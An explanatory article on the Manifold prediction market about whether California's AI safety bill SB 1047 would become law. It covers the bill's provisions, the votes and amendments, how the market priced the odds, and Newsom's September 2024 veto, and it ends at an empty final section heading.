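# The Manifold market on whether California's SB 1047 would become law

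## What was being traded: the bill, the question and the price

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. A question on the betting site Manifold about whether the bill would become law resolved NO the same day, and bets against the bill paid out.

Manifold is a prediction market, a site where people buy and sell claims on future events. The price of a claim is a running estimate of how likely the event is. Most trading there uses play money called mana (Ṁ). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, opened the question "Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?"

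### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), included amendments from August. It covered only very large models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million at market prices. It also placed a developer's duties on anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) thought that no large model then in use was likely to meet the computing threshold, but that the next generation probably would.

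The bill listed extreme harms, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It applied the same threshold to harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, contrasted SB 1047, which dealt mainly with how a company builds a system, with other state AI laws, which deal mostly with a system's outputs.

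Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for these harms. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. It also had to be able to shut the model down promptly, though this duty covered only models and copies "controlled by" the developer, not copies that others had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

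The bill protected employees from retaliation if they took safety concerns to the state attorney general or the labor commissioner, and it let the attorney general sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages.

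### The road to law

A California bill usually needs 21 votes in the 40-seat Senate and 41 in the 80-seat Assembly. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. SB 1047 began in the Senate. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August 2024, and the Senate concurred the next day.

The decision then lay with Governor Newsom. Under the state constitution, as printed in Justia's *California Constitution*, he could sign the bill or return it with his objections. If he did neither by 30 September, it would become law without his signature, though governors seldom let that happen (LAist, 2024).

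A veto was almost certain to be final. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, and legislators had not overridden a veto of a whole bill since July 1979. (The override of February 1980, which some accounts give as the last, restored a single budget item, according to Micheli's *Data on California Veto Overrides* (2024).) Overrides are rare even for bills that passed with enough votes. CalMatters (2024) counted 189 vetoes that year and found that 170 of the bills had passed both chambers with more than two-thirds. The political scientist Dan Schnur told CalMatters that governors tend to respond to an override with more vetoes, especially of bills by the members who defied them. When Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill on drug costs on 28 September, Wiener stopped short of calling for an override, although the bill had passed 70–0 and 38–2. SB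 1047 had much less support. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on the bill tracker FastDemocracy, lists 48 Assembly votes in favour, six fewer than an override needed.

The fair price was roughly the probability that the bill would clear the Legislature, multiplied by the probability that it would then avoid a veto. For illustration, a trader who put these at 80% and 60% should have paid 48%. Once the bill cleared the Legislature on 29 August, the price depended only on what Newsom would do.

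### How a Manifold price forms

Anyone can open a question on Manifold, and whoever opens it also decides how it resolves. Manifold says in its FAQ that moderators overturn a creator's decision only in exceptional circumstances.

Traders buy YES or NO shares. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the bill becomes law and nothing if it does not; a NO share does the reverse. One of each always pays Ṁ1 in total, so the two prices must add up to Ṁ1. When YES is at 50%, a small purchase of NO costs about Ṁ0.50 a share. The buyer makes a profit of about Ṁ0.50 a share if the bill dies and loses the stake if it becomes law. When YES is at 80%, a NO share costs Ṁ0.20 and the possible profit is Ṁ0.80. Anyone who believes the price is wrong has a reason to trade, and the trade pushes the price toward that person's view.

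Manifold first fills an order from other users' standing offers and then from an automated market maker, which uses a formula to price shares from a pool of YES and NO shares, so a buyer does not have to wait for a seller. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, an older technical document, the system creates one YES share and one NO share for every Ṁ1 bet. It gives the bettor some shares of the chosen side and keeps the rest in the pool, so that a weighted geometric mean of the pool's YES and NO share counts stays constant. With equal weights, the product of the two counts stays constant, and the YES price equals the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool.

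In a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares, the price is 50%. If a trader bets Ṁ10 on NO and there are no fees, the pool first rises to 110 of each. The market maker then gives the trader 19.1 NO shares to bring the product of the two share counts back to 10,000, which leaves 110 YES and 90.9 NO. The YES price is now 90.9 divided by 200.9, or about 45%. The trader has paid an average of Ṁ0.52 a share rather than Ṁ0.50 because the purchase moved the price. In a pool ten times as deep, the same bet would have moved the price only to 49.5%. A Manifold price therefore reflects the latest trades and the depth of the pool, and a single confident user can shift it a long way in a shallow market, at least until somebody bets it back.

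According to the encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)*, the site added a second currency, sweepcash, in September 2024 and dropped it the following March. Users could redeem sweepcash winnings, but not mana, for money. Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* says that staff picked certain questions and gave each a sweepcash version, which had the same page, rules and comments as the original but separate trades, and so a separate price. Only adults in 46 US states who had verified their identity could take part. SB 1047 was one of the questions chosen. Any Manifold price for the bill from before September is therefore in mana, while a price from September could be in either currency.

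### The rules of the question

Mowshowitz wrote short rules, which survive on a stored copy of Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* (2024). The question would resolve YES if SB 1047 became law as a "substantively similar bill". Lesser changes did not matter, but a version "gutted so much that it now essentially does nothing" would not count, and neither would a different bill with the same aim. The rules did not mention a signature, so the question would also have resolved YES if the bill had become law without Newsom signing it.

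That left room for judgment, and Mowshowitz, who would make the call, supported the bill. After the veto he wrote on his newsletter, thezvi, that SB 1047 was "by far the most thoughtful bill" of the AI bills Newsom had dealt with. Had Newsom signed a much weaker text, Mowshowitz would have had to decide whether it still counted as SB 1047. It is hard to guess which way he would have leaned, since a disappointed supporter might call a compromise gutted and a hopeful one might call it a win. The sweepcash version avoided this problem because Manifold's staff resolved those markets themselves. In the end he never had to decide, because the final text still had audits, published protocols and penalties, which was far from doing nothing, and Newsom vetoed it anyway.

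A similar Manifold question shows that a creator's reading of a bill can decide how a market resolves. *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* (2024) added the condition that the law had to include a "kill switch", the creator's term for the shutdown duty. Commenters disagreed over whether even the original draft had required developers to shut down copies held by other people. On 23 August the creator said he would resolve the market NO if the bill did not cover copies outside the developer's control. Under that reading, the market would have resolved NO on the final text even if Newsom had signed it.

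The main market's rules called for a NO resolution once the deadline had passed "and the session is over", but the session was not over on 29 September. The California State Assembly (2024) agenda for 2 October listed 30 November as the date of final adjournment and gave 60 days to consider each veto. Read strictly, the rules required the question to stay open for two more months in case of an override. Resolving it early made little difference, because the legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979.

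Two other forecasting sites asked about the same bill in different words. Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, asked whether it would become law by 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 30 September. Its rules, reproduced by the trading-data site Struct, kept the question open until that deadline even after a veto, in case the Legislature overrode the veto. Metaculus, which pools users' probability estimates without trading, asked *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?* and required the governor's signature.

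| If this had happened | Main Manifold market | Polymarket | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom signs the August text | YES | YES | YES |
| Newsom signs a gutted text | NO | YES, on the wording | YES, on the wording |
| The bill becomes law unsigned | YES | Unclear, probably NO | NO |
| The Legislature overrides a veto in November | YES, if the question is still open | NO | NO |

The entry is unclear because an unsigned bill would become law just as Polymarket's deadline expires. Under the state code, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, this happens after the bill has stayed with the governor "through September 30". All of these differences in the rules concern outcomes that were improbable by the end of August, so by then a gap between two sites' prices is better explained by who was trading than by the rules.

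### How heavily people traded it

The stored page gives 103 traders and a volume of 5,994 for the sweepcash version. It also shows a list of top profits that starts at 54,124.72 and a single purchase of 45,192.06 worth of NO, all with the sweepcash symbol. These figures cannot all be in the same currency, because one purchase cannot be seven times the total volume. The purchase was in mana, since a second stored copy of Manifold's page lists it as Ṁ45,192. The profits are almost certainly in mana too, because the top five add up to about 175,000, which traders could not have won in a market with a volume of about 6,000.

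Neither copy has a trader count or volume for the mana version, so its full size is unknown, but it was clearly large by Manifold's standards. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question drew 28 traders and a volume of about Ṁ33,000, and its most successful trader made Ṁ880. The top profit on Mowshowitz's question was about sixty times that.

The big NO purchase was worth only about $45 at 1,000 mana per dollar. Austin Chen, a founder of Manifold, described a move to that rate in an April 2024 comment under Henri's *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* (2024). The purchase is also weak evidence of foresight. The buyer's comment was the single letter "F", internet shorthand for paying respects, and it sits among reactions to the veto. The buyer was probably trying to gain the last few points on a question that the news had already decided.

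According to Struct, Polymarket's question drew 519 traders and $554,000 in volume over 3,360 transactions. That is about five times as many traders as Manifold's sweepcash version had and, even if a unit of sweepcash were worth a full dollar, more than ninety times the volume. So Manifold's main market was "heavily traded" only compared with other play-money questions. Some of Polymarket's volume added little to the forecast. In the last 25 trades that Struct lists, NO sold at 99.8 or 99.9 cents or YES at 0.1 cents, and one user bought more than $3,000 of NO at those prices.

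## February to August 2024: lobbying, amendments and votes

SB 1047 went from introduction to the governor's desk in less than seven months. No Manifold percentages from before September have turned up to show how traders read the bill's progress. The stored copy of the market's page has no price history, and its comments date from around the veto. It is still possible to work out which way each event should have moved the price, and Mowshowitz noted what the price actually did during one week in the spring.

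These were the main votes along the way:

| Date in 2024 | Who voted | Ayes | Noes | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 | 3 |
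| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 15 or 16 | about 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 | 1 |

The Assembly's judiciary and appropriations committees also cleared the bill over the summer. Published counts of the Assembly's floor vote list the same number of ayes but differ by one on the noes.

### An easy passage through the Senate

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February, and by May four legislators, all Democrats, had put their names to it. In California, outside groups can also sponsor a bill, meaning they help write and promote it. The state Senate Judiciary Committee listed three sponsors in its analysis: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. It listed tech companies and labor organizations among the supporters. The opponents at that stage were the Chamber of Progress, a tech trade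 group, and a coalition of industry associations.

Mowshowitz opened the main market in February, when he first wrote about the bill, so its opening price already reflected the bill's introduction. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records the April committee votes, each of which should have raised the price slightly, because a bill can die in any committee. A bigger danger was the Appropriations Committee's suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state money. Many bills never come off it. At the time, SB 1047 proposed both a new state office and a public computing cluster, which gave the committee an easy excuse to stop it.

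All seven members voted on 6 May to put the bill on the list, a routine step that did not indicate support. Ten days later, the five Democrats voted to release it and the two Republicans did not vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The vote to release the bill probably justified a larger rise in the market price than any other news before the Senate's floor vote.

The bill drew little attention at first, despite articles in the *San Francisco Chronicle* and the *Washington Post*. That changed in the spring with a burst of strong objections on Twitter and Substack, according to Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* Part of the alarm came from a claim that the Legislature was fast-tracking the bill, a claim Mowshowitz thought was wrong. In the week of the outcry, around the start of May, he wrote, without giving a number, that the bill still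 had a substantial chance according to Manifold and that the market had not moved on the news.

Traders may have judged that an online argument would not sway state senators. If so, they were right about the Senate, which passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. But the price could also have stayed flat because hardly anyone was trading that week, and the two explanations can't be distinguished without volume figures.

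The Senate vote should have raised the price, though by less than the margin suggests, because the bill's passage was largely predictable. Three committees had already approved it without a vote against, and Democrats held far more than the 21 seats needed to pass it. Governor Newsom had given traders very little indication of whether he would sign it. When the bill came up in May, he equivocated, saying that lawmakers had to respond to calls for regulation without overdoing it, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

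### Investors object, and the bill shrinks

The Senate's lopsided vote drew investors into the debate over the bill. Midha and Harris (2024) wrote in *California's Senate Bill 1047*, for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the bill "wasn't garnering much attention" until the Senate passed it. More than 140 startups, led by the incubator Y Combinator, signed an open letter against it.

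Wiener narrowed the bill in June. Until then it had covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or about as capable as one trained on that scale in 2024. The amendments dropped the capability test and added a second condition, that the computing had to cost more than $100 million. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, objected that this would loosen the law as computing got cheaper. He cited a rough estimate from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that rate $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model could exceed the original limit by 40% and still not be covered. Clark's other figure was $110 million, on rented chips of an older type. At that price, any model over the original limit would also have met the cost condition.

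The June text also settled who was responsible for a modified model. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's model took on the developer's duties if it used more than 25% of the computing that went into the original. Otherwise, the original developer kept them. Mowshowitz welcomed this rule, which was close to one he had proposed. He blamed the cost condition on "a bunch of industry lobbyists and hyperbolic false claims".

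The June changes were good news for YES holders, since a bill that covered only a few rich companies should have had fewer opponents. The first Assembly committee passed the bill on 18 June with no votes against, though none of its three Republicans voted (Open States). In mid-July Fortune (2024) reported that the bill had so far "moved swiftly towards becoming law".

The concession did not satisfy Andreessen Horowitz. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, published on 19 June, Midha (2024) acknowledged the cost threshold but still objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. The objection was strongest for open models, because anyone can download and alter their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the developer cannot supervise the copies. Supporters replied that a company spending more than $100 million on one model could afford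 to check it before release.

### What the August amendments changed

By early August the bill was being widely discussed in Silicon Valley, according to *The brewing storm over California's AI bill* (Albergotti, 2024). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had sent a letter offering to support the bill if it was changed, and on 15 August Wiener accepted much of what the company wanted. He said he believed he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024).

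The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have collected developers' safety reports and issued guidance. They also removed the criminal penalties. Earlier drafts had required developers to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury, and critics had warned that engineers could go to jail over a mistake on a form. Mowshowitz had thought this far-fetched, because prosecutors almost never bring perjury cases over government forms. If he was right, Wiener lost little by dropping the provision and deprived his opponents of one of their best talking points.

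The change of legal standard was more fundamental. The bill had required a developer to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause the harms the bill listed. The amended version required it to take "reasonable care" to prevent them. This is the ordinary test in negligence law, which asks what a sensible person would have done given the risks and the burden of precautions. A developer could now comply by acting carefully, even if it was still unsure how the model would turn out, whereas the earlier wording had required it to reach a justified conclusion about the model.

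The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that led to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024). A court could still issue an injunction earlier, for example ordering a company to fix a serious vulnerability before it continued selling the model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of the AI industry, complained that the state could now use the law only after something terrible had happened. That was an overstatement, because the state could still seek injunctions, but a company deciding how much to spend on safety would have had less to fear from the law than before.

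In *AI #78*, posted the following week, Mowshowitz checked the new text against Anthropic's letter. He found that Anthropic got three of its six major requests outright and most of two more, but the bill kept its requirement that cloud companies check who was buying very large amounts of computing power. Of nine minor requests, Anthropic got five fully or almost fully and three in part. Wiener refused to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, because 72 hours matched the existing rule for cybersecurity incidents.

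Mowshowitz thought the new version was more likely to pass than the old one but would do less good. His view of its substance also mattered to traders because he would resolve the market. He had called the bill "severely weakened" in June, but in August he still thought it "highly useful". Holders of YES shares therefore had little reason to worry that he would treat the amended text as gutted.

Several sceptics became less critical of the bill after it was amended. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said the amendments further addressed his two main worries, which were that a fixed computing limit would eventually cover everything and that the shutdown duty might effectively ban open models. He did not endorse the bill. Samuel Hammond, an economist who had thought earlier drafts went too far, now called it "a very reasonable bill". Charles Foster, who had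 spotted loopholes in those drafts, decided it was "not a bad bill". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

None of these people had a vote in Sacramento, so their change of mind could help the bill only by making it safer for politicians to support. At the same time, the bill drew new opposition from people Newsom knew much better.

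### The case each side made

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed the bill in a letter that August, saying that AI rules should come from the federal government, not the states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that supporters also thought federal rules would be ideal, but saw essentially no chance of Congress acting soon. This is a strong reply on timing, but a weaker one to a company that would rather wait for one national rule than prepare for fifty state ones.

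Meta and Google also opposed the bill, as did eight of California's Democratic members of Congress, who wrote directly to Newsom. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, conceded after the August amendments that the bill was "considerably better" but still opposed it. She argued that there was little evidence for the dangers it addressed, that its thresholds had no scientific basis, and that it would hurt open-source developers by making them liable for later uses of their models. She also thought that defence against nuclear and biological threats was a federal job. She did not say what further changes would lead her to support the bill. Mowshowitz replied that a developer would be liable only if its failure to take reasonable care had contributed to a catastrophe.

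Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She relied heavily on Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had warned that it would stifle innovation, and said she wanted small entrepreneurs and academics to dominate AI instead of big tech. Mowshowitz found this baffling because the bill applied only to very large developers, and he pointed out that Pelosi had named no provision she wanted changed. Wiener replied to Pelosi that California had often legislated before Congress and that Congress had sometimes followed.

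The writer Dean Ball had a more basic objection. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he accepted that if AI already posed the dangers the bill's supporters feared, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways of dealing with them. But he did not think it did, and he argued that "public policy should react to known facts". No amendment could have met this objection. Supporters thought the facts about a catastrophe would be known only after it had happened.

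The sponsors presented the bill as modest. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described it as light-touch legislation that would protect the public while leaving developers free to innovate. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, backed the bill, and Hinton had called the February version a very sensible approach. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, endorsed it in late August. Employees of the leading AI labs and a group of Hollywood artists wrote letters supporting it in September, after the Legislature had passed it.

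Mowshowitz also claimed that the bill was popular, with tech workers supporting it by roughly 65% to 25%. As a supporter of the bill, he played down Pelosi's statement, arguing that a real effort by her to fight it would have looked less clumsy. Pelosi had no say over how the Assembly voted, but she and Newsom both came out of San Francisco Democratic politics, and a governor with national ambitions had reasons to care what she thought. Her statement therefore gave traders more reason to lower their estimate of the chance that Newsom would sign the bill than of the chance that it would pass.

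### The floor votes, and why they settled so little

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August with seven votes to spare, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day with nine to spare. Andrews wrote in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that the tension around the bill had not been enough to stall it. This was the last step in the Legislature that could raise the main market's price. On the figures in the earlier example, the fair price would have risen from 48% to 60%, the assumed chance of escaping a veto. A bigger majority would not have justified a much higher price.

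Between May and August, the noes in the Senate rose from one to nine, while the ayes fell only from 32 to 30. Most of the increase in noes matches a drop in the number of senators who did not vote, from seven to one. Senators who had not voted in May were willing to go on record against the bill once the lobbying had started.

Seven Democrats in the Assembly voted no, according to a commenter on the forum thread *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*. He guessed, without checking, that few bills reaching Newsom had drawn that many Democratic no votes. He also suspected that not voting was "just a polite way to vote No". If he was right, the spring's unanimous committee votes were less unanimous than they looked.

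A week before the floor votes, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #78* that the bill's fate depended on Newsom. He wrote that it would almost certainly become law if Newsom wanted it and would fail if Newsom did not, because the Legislature never overrides a veto. If Newsom made it known that he would veto the bill, Mowshowitz added, it probably would not even reach his desk. Mowshowitz noted that Newsom had not yet revealed his position.

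The last part of that argument implies that the floor votes were some evidence of whether Newsom would sign. As a rough example, suppose a trader thought a signature and a veto equally likely, and expected the bill to pass unless legislators learned of a planned veto and shelved it. If legislators had a one-in-five chance of learning of such a plan, the bill's passage should have raised the trader's estimate of a signature from 50% to about 56%. If they had a four-in-five chance, it should have raised the estimate to about 83%.

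Because Newsom was keeping quiet, the smaller figure was the more sensible guess. California legislators also do not reliably hold back bills that the governor dislikes, and Newsom vetoed 189 of the bills they sent him that year.

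## September 2024: the governor's decision and the NO resolution

Newsom had until 30 September to act on SB 1047. At some point between the bill's final passage and the middle of September, Manifold traders put the chance of a veto at about 50%. Polymarket's price for the bill becoming law was 46% on 17 September before it dropped sharply that day, according to thezvi.

### Why traders saw a coin toss

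The governor vetoes only about 15% of the bills that reach him, so even odds of a veto already implied that SB 1047 was a very unusual bill. In an online discussion while the bill was on Newsom's desk, one poster asked the three people with the largest NO positions on Manifold why the odds of a veto were so high. The poster saw reasons for Newsom to sign: polls favoured the bill, he might not want to look soft on big tech, and he might want the leading AI companies to be more open about their work.

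Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher and one of the three, put the chance of a veto at about 80%. He thought Newsom would not want to anger Pelosi or the tech industry and had little to gain by signing. He gave little weight to the base rate because most bills cause far less controversy and it was very unusual for Pelosi to denounce a state bill. Another participant believed she had never spoken out against a state bill by a California Democrat.

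Raising the probability of a veto from 15% to 50% requires evidence that is 5.7 times as likely for a bill the governor will veto as for one he won't. Raising it to 80% requires evidence about 23 times as likely. Pelosi's statement might have been that strong, but if she had never made one like it, there was no record of what governors do afterwards. The poster who brought up the base rate accepted that it might be higher for controversial bills, but had seen no evidence of this except the Manifold price. The complaint was fair, because nobody in the exchange counted vetoes among bills with strong opposition, and a trader who cites the market price as evidence that it is correct adds no information.

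The poster also asked why legislators had defied Pelosi and the tech companies if Newsom would not. One answer was that few people notice how a single legislator votes, while Newsom would be personally responsible for signing the bill. He also wanted to be president, so he needed national Democrats and donors more than most legislators did. Legislators may also have resented a member of Congress interfering in state business. Seven Democrats in the Assembly had voted no, which suggested that the bill was somewhat controversial there too.

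The argument based on Newsom's ambition had weaknesses. One participant pointed out that Pelosi would be 88 by the next presidential election. Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee that autumn, and KQED's *California Blinks* described Newsom's presidential hopes as presumably on hold. Still, a governor who expects to run for president one day has little reason to antagonize wealthy people early.

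Traders who agreed that NO was underpriced could still expect very different returns. With NO at Ṁ0.50, someone who put the chance of a veto at 80% expected to get back Ṁ0.80 a share, a return of 60%. Someone who put it at 60% expected a return of 20%. Someone who trusted the 15% base rate for vetoes should have bought YES instead, for an expected return of 70%.

Another large NO holder gave 60% as his overall estimate and admitted that his position was mostly an emotional hedge. He wanted the bill to become law, and winning mana would be some consolation if Newsom vetoed it. Without that motive he would still have bet on NO, but much less.

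A hedge like this makes a market price harder to interpret. A trader who values mana one and a half times as much after a veto as after a signature, and who thinks a veto is 60% likely, will bet like someone who thinks it is 69% likely. If everyone in the market valued mana this way and thought the true odds were even, they would buy NO until the bill's price fell to 40%. Opponents of the bill could hedge in the other direction by buying YES, and traders with no stake in the outcome could profit by correcting the price. But at least one of the biggest NO positions on Manifold implied more confidence in a veto than its owner had, and other users could not tell this from the price alone.

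### What Newsom said on 17 September

Newsom gave traders their first clear indication of his thinking at Dreamforce, the annual San Francisco conference of the software company Salesforce. He was due to speak on stage with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at 3 p.m. on 17 September, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom Fireside Chat with Salesforce Chair & CEO Marc Benioff* (2024). Reporters could attend, but the public could watch online only from 6:15 p.m., so most traders would have depended on press reports for the first three hours.

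The setting was friendly for a governor with doubts about regulation. Benioff is godfather to Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Newsom signed several bills on election deepfakes on stage, which he conceded was a bit of a "stunt". He called the bills he signed that day "surgical" and contrasted them with SB 1047, which he said had "created its own weather system", according to GovTech's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*.

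Newsom's main worry was the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He wanted to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and said, "I can't solve for everything." On California's lead in AI, he said, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that", according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He thought signing the wrong bills for a few years could seriously damage the state's competitiveness.

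Some of his remarks were more favorable to the bill. He spoke of a deep sense of responsibility to deal with the more extreme concerns about AI, and suggested that people had exaggerated how quickly the bill would disrupt the industry. He also told the Los Angeles Times that he had not decided. TechCrunch thought his remarks did not look promising for the bill, but noted that he may have been playing to the crowd.

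On Polymarket, the price of the bill becoming law fell from 46% to 20% that day. In terms of odds, that was a fall from 0.85 (46 to 54) to 0.25 (20 to 80), a factor of 3.4. Traders therefore acted as if a governor planning a veto was 3.4 times as likely to talk as Newsom did as a governor planning to sign. That would be right if, for example, 85% of governors planning a veto would have made such remarks, and 25% of governors planning to sign.

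The figure seems reasonable, perhaps a little low. Newsom's complaints did not commit him to a decision, and a governor about to sign might want to reassure a room full of tech executives first. But he had just shown that he could please a crowd by signing bills, and he did not need to repeat the opponents' main argument against this one. Doing so gave critics a quotation to use against him if he signed it a few days later.

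Traders who began with different estimates of the chance of a veto should still have disagreed after seeing the same evidence. A trader at 80% would have moved to about 93%, and one at 60% to about 84%. A trader who had stuck to the 15% base rate would have reached only 38% and should still have expected Newsom to sign.

The press was more cautious than the traders. Two days after the event, Lazzaro (2024) described the bill's fate as "still very much up in the air" in *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills*. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported the "chilling effect" remark and said only that Newsom had not revealed his decision. Both descriptions were accurate, but neither mentioned that traders with money at stake now thought a veto about four times as likely as the bill becoming law.

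### Manifold's prices on about 20 September

A stored copy of another Manifold question, *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, shows several of the site's prices from about 20 September. The main market had fallen from near 50% to 26%, which is consistent with that date. The Newsom question had three possible answers, and its page also listed the prices of related questions at the time.

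| Question on Manifold, about 20 September | Price | Implied chance of the bill becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| Main market: will SB 1047 become law this session? | 26% | 26% |
| Will Newsom veto SB 1047? | 75% | 25% |
| Which action will Newsom take? | Sign 17%, veto 77%, neither 6% | 23% |
| Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question | 23% | At least 23% |

The first three agree closely. Unless Newsom vetoed the bill, it would become law with or without his signature, so a 75% chance of a veto implied a 25% chance that it would become law. In the three-way question, the 17% for a signature and the 6% for no action add up to 23%. A trader could have bought one NO share in the main market for Ṁ0.74 and one share each of "sign" and "neither" for Ṁ0.23 in total. Barring an override or a dispute over the rules, the three shares would pay Ṁ1 between them whatever Newsom did, for a profit of Ṁ0.03.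 Rounding and the effect of the purchases on the prices could easily have eliminated that profit.

The copy of the Metaculus question fits less well. Metaculus required Newsom's signature, so if the copy followed the same rules, its price should have matched the three-way question's 17% for "sign". Instead it was 23%, exactly what the three-way question gave for the bill becoming law with or without a signature. Buying "sign" for Ṁ0.17 and NO on the copy for Ṁ0.77 would have cost Ṁ0.94 and paid Ṁ1 in either case, a return of about 6% in ten days. Perhaps the copy's traders overlooked the signature condition, or perhaps nobody thought the profit was worth the effort. The three-way question had only 35 traders and a volume of about Ṁ23,000, so even a modest purchase would have narrowed the gap. The 23% is a price set by Manifold's users, not a Metaculus forecast.

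The 6% for no action looks too high. Governors seldom let a bill become law unsigned, yet that outcome made up about a quarter of the bill's remaining chance of becoming law. People would have held Newsom responsible for a bill this prominent even if he hadn't signed it, though he might have seen some appeal in avoiding a choice between two angry camps. The price may have stayed high because betting against it offered an expected return of only about 5%, even to a trader who thought the true chance was 1%.

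All of these questions were on one site, where the same people could trade on each and had a reason to close any gap. The close match between the main prices therefore does not mean that several groups independently reached the same forecast. Polymarket's 20% on 17 September is better corroboration because it came from a different site with real money at stake, though traders on both sites had heard the same remarks.

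### The veto and the reasons Newsom gave

Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September, a day before the deadline. The Wall Street Journal appears to have reported the veto first. The Manifold trader JBar believed so, and presumed that Newsom had authorised someone close to him to leak the story. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) appeared in Fortune at 6:26 p.m. Eastern time (3:26 p.m. in California).

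Dean Ball suspected that Newsom had vetoed the bill during a San Francisco 49ers football game so that fewer people would notice. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought Newsom wanted to keep the veto quiet because the bill was popular. He cited a poll that found 62% in favour and 25% against. AIPI, which sponsored the poll, had worked out the wording with Ball, a critic of the bill, so slanted questions are a less likely explanation for the result. Mowshowitz accepted that most voters had not thought much about the issue. The football theory has weaker support than the claim that the bill was popular, because by Sunday afternoon Newsom had little more than a day left to act.

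His veto message, which thezvi reprinted in full, gave two main objections. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The second was that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

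In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom disagreed with those who wanted to leave the matter to Congress. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" but had to rest on evidence and science. He pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing and to his own agencies' study of threats to the state's infrastructure. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

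In a press release, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) presented the day's news as part of a wider AI programme and listed other AI bills Newsom had signed. Newsom named three experts to help the state write rules for generative AI: Fei-Fei Li, whose warnings Pelosi had relied on; Tino Cuéllar, who sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

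### Did he mean it?

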